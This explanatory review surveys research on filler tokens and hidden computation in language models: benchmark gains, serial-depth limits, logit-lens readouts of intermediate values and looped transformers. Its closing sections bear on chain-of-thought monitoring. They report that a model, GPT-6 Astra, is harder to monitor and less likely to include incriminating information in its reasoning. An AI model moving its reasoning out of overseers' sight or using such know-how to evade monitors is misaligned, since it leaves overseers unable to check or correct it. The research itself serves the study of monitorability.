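The largest gains in models with published weights come from Brauer and colleagues, who designed tasks with clear intermediate steps. In the simplest, the model recalls one fact and adds a number to it, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" In another, it has to solve a chain of equations. If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, for example, then da is 81 and 3da − 79 is 164. The prompts contained five worked examples with filler. The best filler results were:

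| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| A letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| A letter of a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

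Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on the one-fact task. Scrambling the numbers or letters lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Brauer and colleagues suggest the filler has to be undemanding, perhaps because a disordered sequence disrupts the model.

DeepSeek V3's 30-point gain on equations is surprising given that it gained only 1.3 points, well within noise, on arithmetic in Greenblatt's experiment. The prompts differed in several ways, including the number of examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. In Brauer and colleagues' own experiments, which offer a better comparison, the model gained 3 points on the sum of two facts, 18 on a single fact plus a number and 30 on the equations. So the size of the gain depends heavily on the task, even among tasks with simple arithmetic.

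Greenblatt's follow-up also found large gains on questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-step questions, but only from 5% to 7% on three-step questions. Gemini's figures are again uncertain because the model may have reasoned when it wasn't supposed to.

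### What changed since 2023

The later experiments differ from the one by Lanham and colleagues in the models, the tasks, the examples in the prompt and often the filler. Any of these differences could explain why filler now helps.

How much filler helps depends on the model. Greenblatt gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku the same problems and the same kind of prompt as Opus 4.5, and filler didn't help them. Better models generally gained more, but Qwen3-235B, which was slightly better than Sonnet 4 at the competition problems without filler, gained only 1.1 points while Sonnet 4 gained 5.3. The experiments don't show whether size, training data or training method explains the differences between models. The weakest models could also solve so few of the problems that there may have been little for filler to improve.

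*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) reports that filler raised the accuracy of small models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU and ARC, which were also used in the 2023 experiments. The prompts contained no worked examples. The smallest model gained the most, up to 12.4 points, and the largest gained little.

That is the reverse of Greenblatt's pattern and may have a different cause. The 12.4 points are the best result from a search over six fillers and many lengths. Jang and colleagues took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's choice. Bentham and colleagues found that small models often favor one letter regardless of the question. Filler that weakened this bias would raise accuracy even if the model did no extra work on the problem. Shuffling the options would be one way to check for this.

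The results for DeepSeek V3 show that the choice of tasks matters too. Even real reasoning hardly helped on most of the 2023 tasks, whereas the later tasks mostly require a few steps of calculation or recall that a model can almost manage in one go. But none of these experiments tested a model such as Opus 4.5 on the original eight tasks, so they don't show how much of the change is due to the new tasks.

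Worked examples may help by making filler more familiar. Lanham and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar input slightly impaired their model, and Qwen3-235B's multiplication results give this some support. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 fillers lowered its accuracy when the prompt had no examples, and the average change across all 17 was a drop of 1.8 points. With ten examples that included the filler, all 17 raised accuracy, by 2.1 points on average. With 100 filler tokens, however, the average gain was about the same with and without examples. Examples therefore explain part of the difference for one model, and the same comparison for Opus 4.5 would be useful.

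The choice of dots as filler probably doesn't explain why the 2023 model gained so much less than later models. Dots work about as well as counting for Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, and both models gain far more from dots than the 2023 model did.

### Without reasoning or filler

Filler gains are small compared with the general growth in what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) measured this growth for Redwood Research and several partners in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They had 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, answer questions from 43 benchmarks without writing out any reasoning first. They then estimated each model's time horizon, which is the time a human typically takes on questions that the model gets right half the time.

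GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is wide, from 167 to 691 days, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the human times. Ward and colleagues describe using prompts and output constraints to suppress reasoning, but their summary doesn't mention filler tokens, so it doesn't show whether filler would raise the three-minute estimate.

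In Greenblatt's data on the competition problems, repeating the question lengthened the time horizon by about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3, in models that could make use of the repetition. The benefit of filler levelled off at about the same value. At one doubling every 373 days, that is equivalent to roughly five months of progress.

A model that can do a lot without reasoning may also gain little from filler. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems in the table above without reasoning or filler, so its filler gain of 0.1 points couldn't have been much larger. Yet it was clearly doing several steps of arithmetic that never appeared in its output. The filler gain measures only the additional hidden computation that extra tokens make possible, so it can be close to zero even in a model that does a lot of hidden computation without them.

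OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released after that estimate, seems to continue this trend. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) describes an informal test with 24 prompts and no filler. One prompt requires the model to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and give the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 30%. The post suggests that Astra's looped design, in which information passes through some layers more than once, may be responsible. Looping would add serial depth, which a fixed row of dots can't do.

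## What models compute at filler positions

Filler tokens let a model do more work in parallel, but they can't add serial depth, because information can't move back down through a transformer's layers. To compute a token's vector in layer 10, the model uses the layer-9 vectors of that token and the tokens before it. Each such step can bring in information from any earlier position, but moves it up a layer. In a 60-layer model, a chain of dependent steps therefore can't be longer than 60 layers, whether there are no dots after the question or a hundred.

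A written token does take the model back down. Once the model has picked a word, the word becomes part of the input, and the next pass starts at layer 1 with that word available. If the model writes 100 tokens and then answers, the longest possible chain is

$$60 \times (100+1) = 6{,}060 \text{ layers},$$

compared with 60 for 100 dots.

A model can pass results from its top layers back to its bottom layers only through the token it chooses. DeepSeek V3 has about 129,000 tokens to choose from, so each choice carries at most about 17 bits. A long calculation therefore has to pass through the text repeatedly, with at most 60 layers of hidden computation between two written tokens. This is the main reason to expect that a model must write something down to solve a long problem.

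The limit also applies when the model writes the filler itself. Each dot starts a new forward pass, but a dot that would have come next whatever the model computed carries no result into that pass. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words, and it produced its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7% to 39.2%.

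In a 2026 proposal for measuring hidden computation, Redwood Research counts elementary operations instead of layers. For a standard transformer, it gives the depth as roughly

$$\text{layers} \times (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17),$$

where *d* is the length of each vector and *n* is the number of tokens in the input. For a 60-layer model with vectors of 7,000 numbers and a 60-token question, this comes to 60 × (52 + 6 + 17) = 4,500. With 100 dots added, it is 60 × (52 + 8 + 17) = 4,620. Filler does add a little depth by this count, but less than 3%.

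Complexity theory gives a matching limit. Drawing on proofs by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC0. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input gets, provided that the circuit's size doesn't grow too fast. Filler makes the circuit wider but no deeper, so the model stays within TC0, whereas a long enough written chain of thought can take it outside. Working out where five cups end up after a long series of swaps is probably a problem outside TC0. If it is, filler can't give a transformer a method that works for every number of swaps, unless the number of dots grows exponentially.

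The theorem concerns inputs that keep getting longer. It doesn't rule out gains on a benchmark where each problem takes a few steps, since those steps can fit within 60 layers.

### Small transformers that learned to use dots

Pfau and colleagues showed that a transformer can use the extra width even when the tokens are blank. Their main task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of numbers and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three numbers do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero.

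A list of 12 numbers contains 220 possible triples, and a model can check each one without knowing the result for any other, so with enough positions it can check them all at once. At each dot it can add one pair, then in the next layer look for a third number that completes the triple. At the answer position, it only has to check whether it found a match at any of the dots.

Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer, 34-million-parameter transformers from scratch on 10 million of these problems. With 6 numbers in the list, the models could learn the task with or without dots. With 12 three-digit numbers, accuracy was 100% with dots and 66% without, which they describe as near random, although the models without dots made five times as many passes through the training data. Written reasoning also gave 100%, so the share recovered was 1, compared with about 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on competition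 problems.

But the models needed a lot of help to learn this. In half of their training examples, a written chain listing the sums of the pairs replaced the dots. Each token of this chain showed one of the small calculations that the model would later have to do without writing it out. When the researchers trained three models on dots alone, with 14 numbers per list, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. In eight of nine runs, training on written chains in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't help the models use the dots either.

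Most human reasoning looks more like those dependent chains than a list of independent sums, so in 2024 there was good reason to doubt that ordinary training would teach a model to use filler tokens.

### Attempts to train the skill

The pause tokens of Goyal and colleagues pointed the same way, since introducing them only in fine-tuning, instead of throughout training, gave mixed results.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* describes two attempts to improve Qwen3-235B's ability to benefit from filler tokens. In the first, Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answering four-digit multiplication problems correctly after writing filler. After training, the model was much better at multiplication but gained nothing from filler. On 10,000 problems, it scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without filler, a difference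 well within noise.

In the second, they fine-tuned the model on filler sequences generated by Opus 4.5. Accuracy improved by the same amount with and without filler. Baherwani and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because whatever makes filler useful to Opus 4.5 happens in its internal states, which the copied dots don't contain.

These null results come from one model, which gained little from filler on multiplication even before this training. The reward covered only the answer tokens, so it influenced the filler indirectly. Other training might work better. Something in the training of Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 evidently taught them to benefit from filler, although neither is known to have been trained on it. Predicting ordinary text may already teach a model to compute things several tokens before it needs them, and Pfau and colleagues cite evidence that models do this. A large model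 might then do the same while processing filler dots.

### Following one sum through the dots

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have public weights, so Brauer and colleagues could examine their internal states. In one question they used, the model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80).

They first measured attention, which shows where the model can be getting its information. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 directed up to 15.8% of its attention from the answer position to the question, and most of the rest to the instructions and worked examples. With 100 dots between the question and the answer, the question's share at the same layer fell to 3–4%, and the dots received 18%. At the dots, the model attended to the question and to earlier dots. Much of the information therefore seems to travel from the question to the filler and from there to the answer.

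The researchers read the vectors at the dots with the logit lens, which converts a vector from the middle of the model into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. Across many questions of this kind, the first fact was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second fact at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. For the tungsten question, the order would be 74, 6, then 80. When the model answered incorrectly, both facts were usually still readable but the sum was missing, which suggests that the model recalled the facts but failed to add them.

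Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations task by 30 points, even though each step depends on the one before. This is compatible with the limit on serial depth. In the example from the previous section, the model goes from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164, and four steps fit easily within 60 layers. With filler, the logit lens showed these values forming in the same order of depth as without it, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is visual and covers one task, but the pattern is what one would expect if filler adds width alone.

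A value can be readable without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues transplanted the stored states at the filler positions from one question to another. They used 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. An invented example pairs Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128) with tungsten's atomic number plus 93 (167). If the filler states affect the answer, replacing the states at the Mozart question's dots with those from the tungsten question should make 167 more likely.

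On average, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible tokens, but the model gave that answer outright in only 13% of cases. On the equations task, the answer rose from 236th to 15th, and the model gave it outright in 6.4% of cases. These cases may be so rare because the model can still attend to its own question directly.

The position of each fact mattered too. In sums of two facts, the researchers changed only the first fact and transplanted only the 12 filler positions where it was most readable. This had 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler, while transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect. Filler placed before the question gave no gain on any of these tasks, as expected if the model uses the filler to work on the question.

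### How much of the hidden work is readable

Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the model, removed tokens that scored highly for every question, and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens that remained. They gave this list to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which guessed the values without seeing the question. They counted an attempt as correct if the first two guesses included the true value, or both values where there were two.

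The figures below are percentages, and the column without a judge gives how often the values were simply the top two candidates on the list:

| Task | Model | Without a judge | With Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 94.3 |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 82.3 |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 90.0 |
| A letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 92.7 |
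| A letter of a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 90.2 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 |

The 82–94% range depends heavily on the judge. In the tungsten example, the list might contain the word "tungsten", and Sonnet knows tungsten's atomic number. When the researchers removed everything except numbers from DeepSeek V3's lists, Sonnet's score on sums of two facts fell from 82.3% to 36.4%. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, Sonnet still scored 39.2%. It presumably worked out those facts from the words, so its correct answers there don't show that DeepSeek V3 had computed the numbers at the dots.

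The equations are cleaner evidence because they contain only random numbers and meaningless variable names. The judge added almost nothing on them, and the middle value was still readable 82% of the time.

These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly. The researchers also chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names. The logit lens can detect only what maps onto words in the model's vocabulary, so it could miss a calculation stored in some other form. Nobody had trained these models to hide anything from it.

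### A gain without access to the question

Filler doesn't always help in this way. Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention in Qwen3-235B so that the model couldn't access any earlier text, including the question, at the filler positions. On four-digit multiplication without worked examples, using a count as filler had raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. With attention blocked, accuracy was still 60.7%.

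Almost the whole gain remained, although the filler was the same for every question and the model couldn't combine it with anything from the question. So the states at those positions can't have contained any part of the multiplication. A gain of 3.6 points on 1,000 problems is small, but the log-probability of the answer also rose by nearly the same amount in both filler conditions. In another set of runs with a lower baseline, accuracy was 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with filler, and 48.8% with filler and the block.

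Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may change how the model distributes its attention, or that the greater distance between question and answer may matter. They also cite Zeru Shi and others, who attributed gains from meaningless tokens to shifts in the model's activations and reproduced the gains by changing the activations directly.

This weakens the control in which both research groups moved the filler in front of the question. An effect that depends on having tokens between the question and the answer would also disappear in that control, even if the model did no work on the question at those tokens. Blocking attention can distinguish such an effect from one that depends on the model working on the question at the filler tokens.

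The same model may use filler differently on another task. When Qwen3-235B had to count the variables in a piece of code, animal names as filler improved its accuracy much more than Fibonacci numbers did. Baherwani and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the model's average internal state across the filler. At layer 75, the classifier was right 70.0% of the time with animal names and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. The model's states therefore contained more information about the answer when the filler was more helpful, although the classifier can't show that the model used that information.

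For DeepSeek V3, the transplants are much stronger evidence, because they show that information about the question reaches the answer through the dots. They don't show how much of the accuracy gain comes from that information. With filler present, the model attends less to the question itself, so the dots may partly be supplying information it would otherwise have taken directly from the question. A direct test would be to block the filler's access to the question on the equations task and see whether the 30-point gain disappears.

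A filler gain by itself is evidence that the extra tokens changed the model's performance, and hidden reasoning is one possible cause. The evidence for hidden reasoning is fairly strong for DeepSeek V3 on Brauer and colleagues' tasks and weak for Qwen3-235B on multiplication. For Opus 4.5, it rests on accuracy alone, because researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect or alter the model's internal states.

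### Models that loop their layers

The limit of 60 layers per token assumes that the model uses each layer once. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, can run its 60 layers four times, which allows 240 sequential layers of hidden computation before it writes a token.

In early September 2026, The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). He didn't deny that the model uses recurrence. A week later, Raschka (2026) still treated the architecture as rumor in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

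Doubling a model's depth through looping adds much less than written reasoning can. If the reference model had 60 layers, doubling them would give 120 per token, compared with 6,060 available with 100 written tokens. Astra would still have to write out long calculations. But ordinary models have deepened so slowly that Redwood Research considers a doubling through looping equivalent to years of growth.

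OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. It doesn't mention looping or any other feature of the architecture. Redwood Research says the cause of the decline in monitorability is unclear, but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

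A filler test wouldn't measure the effect of looping, because a looped model runs its loops with or without dots. The extra depth would raise the no-CoT baseline, and the filler gain could stay near zero, as it did for GPT-5.5 on arithmetic. The count that Redwood Research wants AI companies to disclose would also include this depth, and companies can calculate that count from a model's design before training it.
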